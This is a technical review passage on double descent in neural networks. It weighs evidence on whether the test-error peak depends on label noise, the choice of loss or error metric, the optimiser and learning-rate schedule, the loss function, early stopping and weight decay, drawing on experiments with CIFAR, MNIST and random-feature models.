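Model-wise double descent does not need noise added by the experimenter. In the 2019 experiments, six settings without added noise had a peak across model sizes. Three were translation Transformers, two were image classifiers on CIFAR-100, and one was the CIFAR-10 CNN trained with Adam.

Of the six settings, the translation ones are weaker evidence. Their results measure loss rather than error rate, and a network's loss can peak when its error rate does not. A sentence also has many acceptable translations, while the training data usually give only one, so the exact next word is partly unpredictable even when the data contain no mistakes. Excluding translation leaves three peaks in classification error, two of them on CIFAR-100.

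The original digit experiment by Belkin and colleagues also produced a peak without added noise, using 4,000 handwritten digits. Gu, Zheng and Aste revisited this experiment in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, again with 4,000 digits and one hidden layer, but found that test error kept falling as the network grew. A peak formed only when they added 10 or 20 per cent label noise. Belkin and colleagues had trained with squared error, while Gu and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The threshold also moved, from roughly 50 hidden units to about 15. So on nearly the same clean data, the peak depended on how the experimenters trained the network.

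The critics have a much stronger case on epoch-wise double descent, because Nakkiran and colleagues never found it with clean labels. But they report no results over training time for the CIFAR-10 CNN trained with Adam, the only ordinary CIFAR-10 setting where a clean-label peak appeared across model sizes.

Later experiments mostly agree. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 10 per cent random label noise, averaging ten runs for each combination of width and noise level. Networks of width 64 (the standard) and 92 showed strong epoch-wise double descent above 2.5 per cent noise. Below that level, it did not appear at any width.

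*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that epoch-wise double descent disappeared when the label noise was removed, and attributes the effect to "the non-standard training recipe". With the noise present, a linear probe (a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features) predicted the correct labels better than the network itself did, so part of the error came from how the output layer used those features. The probe's advantage also disappeared on clean labels.

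*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports a partial exception. With 20 per cent label noise, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a clear peak in test error early in training. With the original labels, the peaks "are not that apparent, but they also exist". A faint peak in one kind of network does not change the overall conclusion much, but it does show that epoch-wise double descent can occur with clean labels, though it is rare and weak.

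### Mistakes in the original labels

A dataset without added noise can still contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how many. An algorithm flagged images whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five people reviewed each flagged image. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three reviewers agreed with it.

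| Dataset | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the images that the algorithm did not flag. They also describe test or validation sets, but a peak depends on errors in the training set. Training sets built the same way probably have similar error rates.

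The CIFAR-100 peaks, the best counter-evidence from 2019, do little to show that double descent occurs when the labels are correct. Five per cent label noise was enough to give the CIFAR-10 ResNets a peak, and CIFAR-100 already contains at least that share of errors. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* left CIFAR-100 out because its labels are too noisy and ambiguous for a study of small amounts of noise.

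But label errors may not fully explain the CIFAR-100 peaks either. Epoch-wise double descent appeared on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 per cent label noise. If CIFAR-100's label errors, at nearly 6 per cent, acted like random noise, we would expect an epoch-wise peak there too, but the 2019 networks showed none. The comparison is rough, since the datasets differ in more than their labels. Northcutt and colleagues also point out that real mistakes are less random than added noise. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be labelled a cheetah than a CD player. Most reviewers agreed on a particular different label in only 318 of the 585 CIFAR-100 cases, so many of the others are ambiguous pictures. Training the same networks on a corrected CIFAR-100 would show how much of the peak comes from mistakes.

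Wrong labels are a weak explanation for the peak that Gu and colleagues found in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 without added label noise. They suggested that MNIST showed no such peak because it has a lower rate of label errors. But the 2019 CNNs trained with SGD had no peak on the same CIFAR-10 images and labels, so something else must explain why the two sets of CNNs differed.

Gu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.05, while the 2019 runs lasted 1,280 epochs and started at 0.1. Gu and colleagues also use "test error" and "test loss" interchangeably when describing their curves, so the two results may be for different quantities.

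### Is noise a stand-in for difficulty?

Nakkiran and colleagues anticipated the objection that the peak depends on label noise. They believe the peak comes from model misspecification, and that adding label noise is just a convenient way to increase the misspecification.

They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a complicated but fixed rule, such as a cipher applied to the pixels, determines which images get a wrong label and what that label is. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every wrong label, so the best possible classifier does as well as it did before the labels were changed. But if no network in the family can learn the rule, training on these labels is no different from training on random ones, and the networks would show exactly the same double descent. On this view, double descent depends on the network being unable to predict some of the labels, whether or not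 they are random.

The equivalence seems right, and it agrees with linear regression theory, where signal from unseen features acts exactly like label noise. However, the thought experiment assumes misspecification, just as the real experiments add noise. It shows that enough misspecification would produce a peak, but not that models trained on photographs or sentences are misspecified enough to have one.

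The CIFAR-10 ResNets suggest that the mismatch between natural data and the model is sometimes not enough to produce a peak. With clean labels, ResNet18 showed only a plateau under the 2019 protocol. Explaining clean-label peaks by misspecification also risks being circular. Without a separate measure of misspecification, one can judge whether the data were hard enough only by whether a peak appeared. The explanation would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which clean datasets produce a peak before training the networks.

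In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) asked whether a peak can occur without misspecification. Their theory uses a link between prediction and data compression. If a model gives probability q to the label that occurs, an ideal code based on that model needs log(1/q) units to record it, called nats when the logarithm is natural. The average code length is the cross-entropy test loss. Its excess over the shortest possible average comes from not knowing the true distribution.

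Cheng and Spiegel prove that this excess is at most the sum of four terms:

- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the trained model's excess loss when the true distribution is replaced by the closest one that the model family can express.
- **Batch regret:** the worst-case cost of learning from a finite sample, even for the best possible predictor. This can only grow or stay the same as the model family grows.
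- **Prior cost:** the extra worst-case loss from starting with a particular set of prior beliefs about the parameters.
- **The gap between one fitted model and a Bayesian average:** the extra loss from using a single best-fitting model instead of averaging over all models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data.

The theory allows for misspecified models, but the key experiment has no misspecification. Cheng and Spiegel replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, so the correct prediction for any image is a probability of one-tenth for each class. Every network in their family gives this prediction when its final layer is zero, so the approximation term is zero.

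The peak was still there. Five-layer CNNs trained by SGD had an average test loss of 8.66 nats at width 14, whereas giving every class equal probability gives a loss of only 2.30 nats. So the peak doesn't require misspecification when the labels are random. Nor does it in linear regression, where a correctly specified model has a peak if its labels are noisy. The claim that the peak is fundamentally about misspecification is therefore too strong. Both cases fit the weaker claim that the peak requires something in the labels that the model cannot predict from the input but fits anyway.

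The peak also depends on whether predictions come from one network or many. Cheng and Spiegel approximated the Bayesian average by averaging the predicted probabilities of 80 networks, ten from each of eight runs of SGD with random noise added to each step. This average showed no pronounced peak with 20 per cent label noise, and with fully random labels its loss stayed near 2.30 nats. Averaging also improved the predictions of ordinary SGD networks. With 20 per cent label noise, combining 32 or 64 networks stopped classification error from rising at any width. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in loss but did not remove it.

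Much of the peak therefore comes from relying on one of many networks that fit the same noisy labels in different ways. The averages of ordinary SGD networks are better evidence for this than the Bayesian comparison. In the Bayesian case, the extra noise and the prior may keep individual networks from fitting the wrong labels at all, and so they may never reach the threshold. Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the batch regret or the prior cost, so they have not shown that the fourth term dominates in general.

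### A peak in loss without a peak in error

The random-label experiment can show a peak only because Cheng and Spiegel measured loss. When test labels are random, every classifier is wrong about nine times in ten, so its classification error cannot peak. Cross-entropy loss can, because it also depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 100 images wrong and gives the true class a probability of 10 per cent on each of them. Those mistakes add about 0.69 nats to its average loss. If it gives the true class only 0.1 per cent, the same 30 mistakes add about 2.07 nats, so the loss rises while the error rate stays at 30 per cent.

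In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) trained ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100 and saw a clear peak in test loss but none in test error. To produce a peak in error, they made 20 per cent of the labels wrong. They call double descent "an artifact of overfitting" and treat wrong labels as a way to make overfitting more likely. They used the experiments mainly to test effective dimensionality, an alternative to the parameter count as a measure of complexity.

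Nakkiran and colleagues did find a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. They used the same architecture, dataset and original labels as Maddox and colleagues, but trained for 4,000 epochs using Adam at a constant learning rate. Maddox and colleagues trained for 200 epochs using SGD with momentum, a small weight decay and a learning rate that fell a hundredfold. The different results are good evidence that the training protocol affects whether a peak in classification error appears with clean labels. They don't show which part of the protocol is responsible, because so many parts changed together.

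The choice of metric also helps explain a claim about wrong labels in the evaluation data. Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, trained a small network to tell aeroplanes from ships, with 300 CIFAR-10 images for training and 300 for validation. They added wrong labels to the training set, the validation set, both or neither. An epoch-wise peak appeared only when both sets had wrong labels. When only the training set had them, validation loss sometimes levelled off early in training but did not peak. The peak also disappeared when they used 3,000 training images with the same share of wrong labels.

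They concluded that double descent requires noise in both sets. As a general claim this is false, because nearly all the 2019 image experiments measured error against correct test labels and still found peaks. A formula given by Cheng and Spiegel shows why noisy test labels cannot create a peak in classification error. If each test label has probability h of being replaced by a random choice from K classes, then on average:

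noisy error = (1 − h) × clean error + h × (K − 1)/K

Label noise in the test set therefore raises and flattens the error curve but leaves every rise and fall in the same place. This is not true of loss, because noise can change which of two networks has the lower loss. For example, in a two-class problem, two networks might both classify an image correctly, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.999. If the test label is correct, their losses are 0.105 and 0.001, so the more confident network does better. If the test label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, their expected losses are 0.325 and 0.692, so the more confident network does worse.

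Dubost and colleagues measured only loss, so the networks' growing confidence may explain why it rose when the validation labels were noisy, but would not by itself explain why it later fell. They also trained on electrical brain recordings from nine people with epilepsy, where the seizure labels are noisy for practical reasons, and found an epoch-wise peak in loss for six of them. This is useful evidence that double descent can occur with label errors nobody added on purpose, but a peak in loss does not show that the networks' classification error also peaked.

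In an extreme case, Cheng and Spiegel found a pronounced peak in the loss of decision trees on MNIST even with clean labels, where the known error rate is lowest. But a single tree that fits its training data exactly gives each class a probability of either zero or one. The researchers replaced zeros with 10⁻¹² to keep the loss finite, so each of the tree's mistakes had a loss of 27.6 nats. Averaging several trees produces less extreme probabilities, which lowers the loss even if the number of mistakes hardly changes. The peak is real by this measure, but its height depends heavily on how the researchers score confident mistakes.

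### How networks fit wrong labels

Large networks can fit many wrong labels and still classify new images well. One proposed explanation is that they isolate the mislabelled images. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking each mislabelled training image, finding the correctly labelled images with the most similar features in the network's last hidden layer, and checking whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. If a frog labelled "ship" has features most similar to those of correctly labelled frogs, the training images most similar to a new frog will probably be correctly labelled too, and the wrong label will have little effect on how the network classifies it.

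The results on handwritten digits fitted the explanation. Near the threshold, about 70 per cent of mislabelled digits were among images of their true class. In larger networks, the share rose to nearly 100 per cent as test accuracy recovered. In CNNs on CIFAR-10, the share reached about 60 per cent, dipped near the peak and then returned to about 60 per cent.

In ResNet18s, however, it fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there. The mislabelled images had ended up among images of the class they were wrongly assigned to. The ResNets still showed a second descent, so a second descent does not require this kind of isolation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the result contradicts their hypothesis, though they note that large CNNs classified test images better than large ResNets when noise was added.

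In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) followed a similar process over training time. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, using Adam at a very low learning rate. The largest had six hidden layers and trained for 100,000 epochs. The others had four and two hidden layers and trained for a million epochs.

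The largest network learned the correctly labelled images in its first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, when the network had almost finished fitting them. Test loss then fell again. In the two smaller networks, test loss levelled off or rose and did not fall again, even though both eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about as well as the largest network did.

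So wrong labels were not enough to produce double descent, even when a network fitted them and separated them internally from the correct ones. As training went on, the average activity in the later layers grew further apart for correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class. This separation was about as strong in the middle-sized network as in the largest, but only the largest had a second descent.

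The three networks that Kubo and colleagues match to the small, medium and large cases from 2019 fit those cases only loosely. In 2019, the smallest networks kept improving with training and the medium ones got worse. In the newer experiment, the smallest network got worse and the medium one levelled off. The cause of the difference is hard to identify from only three networks, which differ in both depth and width. All three were trained on noisy labels, so the experiment shows how one network recovered from fitting noise but cannot show whether the peak needs noise.

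### When noise removes the benefit of size

Label noise can make an existing peak taller, but it can also change the curve at large widths, where Xue and colleagues found a "final ascent". Noisy experiments may therefore be an unreliable way to study a small effect.

Their linear theory explains this by dividing test loss into squared bias, the variance that would exist with perfect labels, and the variance due to label noise. As the network widens, bias falls, and the variance with perfect labels rises and then falls. Those two parts alone can produce either double descent or a steady fall in loss. The variance due to label noise keeps rising, and with enough noise it outweighs the reductions in the other two.

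The theory also explains why stronger regularisation makes the final ascent more visible. In the limit of many training examples per input variable, the noise variance in very wide networks approaches the same ceiling whatever the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, it reaches the ceiling as soon as the width equals the number of input variables, and then stays flat. With a moderate penalty (0.05 in the theory's scaled units), the formula gives 71 per cent of the ceiling at that width and 99 per cent at ten times that width. The penalty helps networks of intermediate width most, so the widest ones look worse by comparison.

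Training methods designed to resist wrong labels had a similar effect. Xue and colleagues saw no final ascent without such a method when they trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the labels wrong. When they used early-learning regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising wrong labels late in training, the ascent appeared on the full dataset with only 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

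They found a related pattern with real labelling mistakes in a collection of car photographs. They prevented a random share of the network's weights from training, rather than changing its width. With either 30 or 70 per cent of the labels wrong, test loss was lowest when only some of the weights could train. Results from heavily mislabelled data can therefore exaggerate the peak that an engineer with clean labels would see, and hide the benefit of making the network larger.

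## Does the peak depend on the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule?

A pair of results from 2019 looks like direct evidence that the optimiser matters. Nakkiran and colleagues trained the same five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 with Adam and with SGD, using the original labels and no augmentation. Test error had a peak across widths with Adam but not with SGD.

The Adam and SGD runs also differed in length and learning-rate schedule. Adam took about three times as many steps, at a constant learning rate. SGD's learning rate fell so far that its 500,000 steps were equivalent, in total learning rate, to only about 31,000 steps at the starting rate. Either the shorter run or the falling learning rate could have removed the peak. SGD does not always prevent a peak, since Nakkiran and colleagues found one when they used it to train the same kind of CNN on CIFAR-100 with clean labels for a million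 steps.

In a separate experiment, they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and 20 per cent label noise, using Adam, plain SGD and SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). They ran each optimiser with three learning-rate schedules: a constant rate, one that shrank with the inverse square root of the step count, and one that dropped whenever training loss stopped improving. An epoch-wise peak appeared in every case, and its timing shifted with when the network reached the interpolation threshold.

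With a fifth of the labels wrong, the optimiser and schedule changed when the peak came during training but did not prevent it. This doesn't explain the difference between SGD and Adam on clean labels, because the sweep used wrong labels and followed networks over training time. Testing the same nine combinations across widths, with clean labels, would have been more informative.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, compared optimisers across model sizes, though again with noisy labels. They trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113. The networks had widths from 17 to 4,097 and trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, for 200,000 passes through the data. Test error showed double descent with Adam, AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) and Muon, a newer optimiser that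 evens out each weight matrix's update across directions. SGD learned so slowly that it needed careful tuning to generalise at all.

### Why gradient descent is slowest at the threshold

*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) proposes that convergence speed explains most such differences. It starts from the condition number of the feature matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. This ratio is highest where the number of features p equals the number of examples n, because the smallest singular values there are close to zero. Small singular values make an exact fit unstable and gradient descent slow.

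The effect is easiest to see along a single direction with singular value d. Let y be the part of the labels that lies along this direction, and let a be the learning rate. If gradient descent on half the squared error starts from zero, the coefficient after t steps is:

w(t) = (y/d) × [1 − (1 − a d²)^t]

The first factor is the exact fit, which is very large when d is small. The bracket is the share of the exact fit that training has reached so far. Suppose y is pure noise of size 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Along a strong direction with d = 1, the coefficient reaches its final value of 0.5 within 100 steps. Along a weak direction with d = 0.01, the exact fit is 50, and training takes far longer to get there:

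| Steps | Coefficient | Noise not yet fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 4.76 | 0.452 |
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 0.184 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0 | 0.00002 |

A model that stops after 1,000 steps has hardly fitted the noise in the weak direction, so its training loss is higher but its predictions are better. *Understanding the Role of Optimization and Loss Function in Double Descent* (Liu, 2023), a master's thesis on the same line of experiments, describes "two antagonistic forces". The high condition number slows training, which lowers the peak, while better or longer optimisation restores it.

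A classifier gets an image right when the correct class has the highest output, even if that output is far from its target. A model can therefore classify every training image correctly while its squared loss is well above zero. It has reached the interpolation threshold by the usual test of zero training error, but it has not yet made the exact fit that raises test error.

### Removing the peak and bringing it back

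Liu and Flanigan tested the idea mainly on random-feature models, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained linear one. They used 500 handwritten digits with their original labels, up to 2,500 features, and squared-error loss. By default, they trained with SGD and momentum for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They used no weight decay or early stopping. Under these conditions, test error peaked at p = n, which is further evidence that a peak doesn't need added label noise.

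They then changed one setting at a time. The table lists changes that reduced or removed the peak, with values from Liu's thesis, and shows what happened when training ran longer.

| Changed setting | Default | Extra training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 times | peak returned, same curve as default |
| Learning rate shrinks every 8 steps | constant | 10 times | peak returned |
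| All 500 images in one batch | 32 images | 16 times | peak returned, same curve as default |
| Pixel values not normalised | normalised | 10 times | peak returned |
| Inputs scaled to 0.2 | 1 | 10 times | peak returned |
| Random first-layer weights scaled to 0.2 | 1 | 10 times | peak returned |
| Sigmoid activation | ReLU | 10 times | peak returned |

The two exact matches are the most informative results. An epoch takes 16 steps with batches of 32 and one step with a single batch of 500. When the single-batch run was trained for 16 times as many epochs, to equalise the number of steps, the difference between the curves disappeared. The randomness of small batches therefore had no visible effect of its own. Training with a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as long also gave the same curve, as the formula predicts when each step is small.

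A lower learning rate removed the peak at p = n but hardly changed test error in models with more than three features per example.

Liu and Flanigan also replaced SGD with exact numerical solvers, adding only a tiny penalty for stability. At p = n, the error of the Cholesky solver, which computes the least-squares fit directly, approached that of random guessing, while SGD's error rose only slightly. So even their default training protocol, chosen to make the peak visible, produced only part of the peak that an exact fit produces.

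With the slow settings, models in the runs that restored the peak usually trained 200 to 400 times longer than they needed to reach zero training error, which Liu and Flanigan consider unrealistic for large networks. With the default settings, models near the threshold reached zero training error after about 50 epochs. The peak took at least 200 epochs to appear, then grew as training loss continued to fall. Training for four times as long is still more than many engineers would allow, but it is not absurd.

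Slow convergence may explain the missing SGD peak in 2019. The 2019 schedule cut the learning rate about 31-fold over the run. In the table, the schedule that reduced the rate every 8 steps cut it about 45-fold, and ten times more training restored the peak. However, a decaying schedule does not always remove the peak. *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* (Liu, Suykens and Cevher, 2021) found double descent in both theory and experiment, with constant step sizes and with steps that shrank as a power of the step count.

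Liu and Flanigan's evidence comes from small models and small datasets. Their results mostly held when they repeated the tests on clothing images and CIFAR-10, and with two-layer networks in which both layers were trained. The mish and softsign activation functions produced a peak in the random-feature models but not in the two-layer networks. They suggest that poor optimisation could also explain other reports of activation functions that produce no peak, which would include the SiLU result in adversarial training, but they did not rerun that experiment.

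They conclude that double descent occurs "if and only if" the optimiser finds a sufficiently low-loss minimum. This is too strong, because they do not specify in advance how low the loss must be, so any missing peak can be explained by saying the loss was not low enough. Their narrower result is more useful. In these models, several seemingly unrelated settings affect the peak by changing how closely the model fits its training data.

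### When unfinished training causes the peak

Theory also allows the opposite effect, in which the peak comes from training too little. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, studied least squares after a finite number T of gradient-descent steps. Their upper bound on the excess risk depends on λ, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the inputs' sample covariance matrix. This is the square of the smallest non-zero singular value, divided by n. The two main terms are:

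(1 − aλ)^(2T) × D² + 4s²/(nλ²)

Here D is the distance from the starting coefficients to the true ones, and a and s² are the learning rate and noise variance, as before. The full bound also has sampling terms that do not depend on T. Both terms shown here are largest where λ is smallest, near p = n. The first is the part of the signal that gradient descent has not yet fitted, and it shrinks with every step. The second comes from fitting noise, and more training does not reduce it.

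For independent features of variance one, λ is roughly (√g − 1)², where g = p/n. At a learning rate of 0.1, after 1,000 steps, the factor multiplying D² is practically zero at g = 0.5 and g = 2, but about 0.59 at g = 0.9. After 10,000 steps, the latter falls to about 0.005. So with noiseless labels, unfinished training creates the peak in the bound and longer training shrinks it, the reverse of what Liu and Flanigan saw.

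The error itself may not peak even though this upper bound does, because the bound assigns the whole distance D to the slowest direction, while gradient descent may learn most of the signal quickly along others. Kuzborskij and colleagues did report a peak in a small noiseless simulation with 20 examples and up to 100 features. But the first term can't exceed D², the squared distance at the start, while the noise term has no upper limit, so the very tall peaks that exact solvers produce must come from noise or from something that acts like noise.

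This probably reconciles the two results. Liu and Flanigan added no label noise to the digits, but a linear combination of random features cannot express the labels perfectly, and the part it cannot express acts like noise. With longer training, the model fits more of that part. Whether a peak shrinks or grows with more training is therefore a useful clue to its cause, and in their experiments it grew.

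Kuzborskij and colleagues also looked for the pattern in neural networks. They used squared error to train networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of digits or clothing. Test error had a small peak at about 1,000 hidden units, and the smallest eigenvalue of the hidden layer's signals dipped there throughout training. With three hidden layers, the dip was deeper and the test error rose more.

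The peak is surprisingly late, near 1,000 hidden units. By the parameter count that Belkin and colleagues used for their digit networks, about 13 units should be enough to fit 1,000 images in ten classes. At 1,000 units, the last layer alone has enough weights to fit the data. These networks behaved more like random-feature models than the parameter count suggests, even though their first layer was trained too.

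### Squared error and cross-entropy

Most of these experiments used squared error, whereas image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. In Liu's thesis, the choice of loss mattered more than the speed of training. Random-feature models trained with cross-entropy had no peak, even when Liu ensured fast convergence and then trained them ten times longer.

Liu attributes this to the shape of the loss. Squared error penalises an output above its target even when the image is already in the right class, whereas the cross-entropy penalty keeps falling towards zero as the classifier grows more confident. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on losses like cross-entropy leads to the boundary with the largest margin. A linear support vector machine finds the same boundary, and support vector machines showed no peak in the early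 studies either.

To test the explanation, Liu changed squared error so that it no longer penalised outputs above 1 for the correct class or below 0 for the others, and the peak disappeared. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below certainty and so penalises overconfidence, made a peak appear when added to cross-entropy. In a loss that mixed cross-entropy with squared error, the peak was higher when squared error had more weight.

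These are good controlled comparisons, though Liu's name for the decisive property, an "exponential tail", doesn't quite fit. The modified squared error has no such tail, since it is exactly zero once every output passes its target. It resembles cross-entropy in that it does not penalise confident correct answers.

The thesis also contains a result that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. When Liu used a variant of Newton's method to minimise logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), test error at p = n again approached that of random guessing. One possible reason is numerical error in the solver. Another is that ordinary training on cross-entropy approaches its limit so slowly that taking ten times more steps makes little difference.

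The loss function may explain why Gu and colleagues did not reproduce the clean-label peak that Belkin and colleagues found on handwritten digits. It may also have affected the 2019 translation experiments, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained those Transformers with 10 per cent label smoothing, the same change that brought back the peak in Liu's models.

Cross-entropy does not prevent double descent in general. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their image classifiers with it and still found peaks on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Liu and Lu used it for modular arithmetic and found peaks with several optimisers and activation functions, though always with wrong labels in the training set. Liu's claim holds best for small models that can easily separate clean data.

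### The learning rate can change the solution

In the random-feature experiments, a lower learning rate only delayed the result, but in networks that learn their own features, it can change the result. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, trained one-hidden-layer networks on 4,000 handwritten digits. Test loss fell for a second time between 50 and 1,000 hidden units but rose again in wider networks, which looked like a limit on the benefit of size.

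The training protocol had changed as well. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 up to 2,000 hidden units and 0.001 above that. They retrained a network with 5,000 units to see whether the rise came from insufficient training:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.515 |
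| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.048 |

At the higher learning rate, test loss was about a tenth as large and the double descent curve returned. The rise in the widest networks was therefore an artefact of the training protocol. Belkin and colleagues also varied their training rules with network size in the original digit experiment, so the protocol may have affected their results too.

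Kim and colleagues suggest that the slower runs had not converged, since gradient descent can take extremely long to reach its limit, but more probably the larger steps led the network to a different solution that also fits the training data. The runs in the second and fourth rows of the table have the same product of learning rate and epochs, so if a lower rate only slowed the network down, as in Liu and Flanigan's models, their test losses should be similar. Instead, they differ by a factor of more than ten. Images of the first layer also support this explanation, because they show recognisable features at the higher rate and much less clear ones at the lower rate.

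This evidence comes from a single width, and the figures are losses, so the share of misclassified digits may differ much less. A second experiment makes the evidence more credible. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 500 examples of a noisy regression problem, multiplying their usual learning rates by factors from 2/3 to 1.5. Below 500 hidden units, test error hardly changed. Above 500, it differed noticeably at the larger multipliers, although training error was close to zero throughout.

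The same regression problem also produced an ordinary peak when the learning rate was the same at every width. In networks with one hidden layer, mean squared test error was 3.75 at 16 units, rose to 5.00 at 175, where training error had just reached zero, and fell to 3.32 at 1,000. In networks with two hidden layers, it rose only slightly, from 3.43 at 16 units to 3.78 at 50. A change of learning rate cannot explain this peak, although the exact heights are uncertain because there were five datasets and standard deviations of up to 0.95.

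### Unusually long training, or a property of the fit?

Given these results, the peak may be either an artefact of training for far longer than usual or a property of the solution that fits the data exactly, which ordinary training stops before reaching.

For random-feature models with squared error, the second description is right about the cause. An exact solver has no learning rate, batch size or number of epochs, yet it produced the highest peak. At p = n there is normally only one exact fit, so every method that fits the data exactly gives the same result. The first description is still right about practice, because someone who trains such a model slowly and stops once it classifies every training image correctly may never see a peak.

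Deep classifiers are harder to describe in this way because they may have no single "exact fit". Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, it can usually keep reducing cross-entropy by making its outputs larger, so training approaches a limit but never reaches it. In the linear case, that limit is the maximum-margin boundary, which gives no reason to expect a peak. If the learning rate affects which solution training finds, as the 5,000-unit network suggests, then a peak or a second descent can depend on a solution that only some training protocols find.

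The evidence for deep networks also differs between noisy and clean labels. With many wrong labels, peaks appeared under every optimiser and schedule in the 2019 sweep, and under two more optimisers in the modular arithmetic networks, so it would be misleading to call them an artefact of one training recipe. With clean labels, the case that the peak is an artefact is much stronger, as the conflicting CIFAR-100 results of Nakkiran and colleagues and Maddox and colleagues already suggested.

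The missing SGD peak on CIFAR-10 could still fit either description. If the training loss of the CNNs near the threshold was still falling after 500,000 steps, a longer run might produce the peak that appeared with Adam. If the loss had already levelled off as low as Adam's, SGD had found solutions that fit equally well but predict better, and slow convergence would not explain the missing peak.

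## Do early stopping and tuned regularisation remove the peak?

A slow optimiser can hide the peak by accident, because training ends before the model fits its data closely. Engineers often prevent a close fit on purpose, through early stopping or a penalty on large weights. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that with appropriate regularisation of this kind, double descent "is no longer expected to appear". There is a proof of a similar result for linear regression. For deep networks, the evidence comes from a small number of experiments, one of which conflicts with the claim.

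### Stopping at the best point

Nakkiran and colleagues tested early stopping in the appendices of their 2019 paper by taking the lowest test error that each network reached during training. This usually gives slightly better results than early stopping in practice, where an engineer has to choose the stopping point using separate held-out data.

Stopping each network at its best point removed the peak across model sizes in the translation Transformers, and test loss was much lower than at the end of training. Early stopping also removed the peak in five-layer CNNs trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent label noise. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, where a peak across widths remained.

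Early stopping may have changed very little in the exception because the medium-sized networks reached their lowest test error near the end of training, after they had fitted the data. Nakkiran and colleagues found no epoch-wise double descent in that setting, and this explanation would hold if the medium-sized networks' test error also kept falling or rose only slightly. The training error at the point where each network's test error was lowest would show whether it is right.

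One exception is enough to refute the claim that early stopping always removes the peak, especially with such a generous stopping rule, but it can't support much more than that. It comes from one architecture, one dataset and one optimiser setting, and the paper mentions no repeated runs for it, although some of the paper's other experiments average five runs. CIFAR-100 also has many labelling errors of its own, and Maddox and colleagues found no such peak under a shorter training protocol. Until someone repeats the experiment, the safest reading is that early stopping usually removes the peak.

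### One penalty for every size

The same appendices contain two experiments on weight decay. In the first, Nakkiran and colleagues trained CNNs of many widths on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, using the same weight decay at every width. The peak was still there with a weight decay of 0.0005.

In the second, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 with 20 per cent label noise and varied the weight decay from 0 to 0.1. The results looked much like model-wise double descent, but with weight decay varied instead of width. Strong weight decay keeps the network from fitting its training data. As weight decay is reduced, the network crosses the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks before falling again. The runs were somewhat unstable because they all started at the same learning rate, and Nakkiran and colleagues call the result preliminary.

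If this holds, a moderate penalty can be worse than either a strong one or none at all, so an experiment's description needs to give the strength of the penalty as well as saying that it "used regularisation". Liu and Lu reached a similar view in their arithmetic experiments, where test accuracy stopped improving as the networks widened for two of the activation functions. They suggest that choosing the right penalty may help more than adding width.

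### The best penalty in linear regression

Linear regression shows how much a well-chosen penalty can help. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Ordinary least squares divides the labels' component along each singular direction by the singular value d, whereas ridge regression multiplies it by d/(d² + nλ), where n is the number of training examples.

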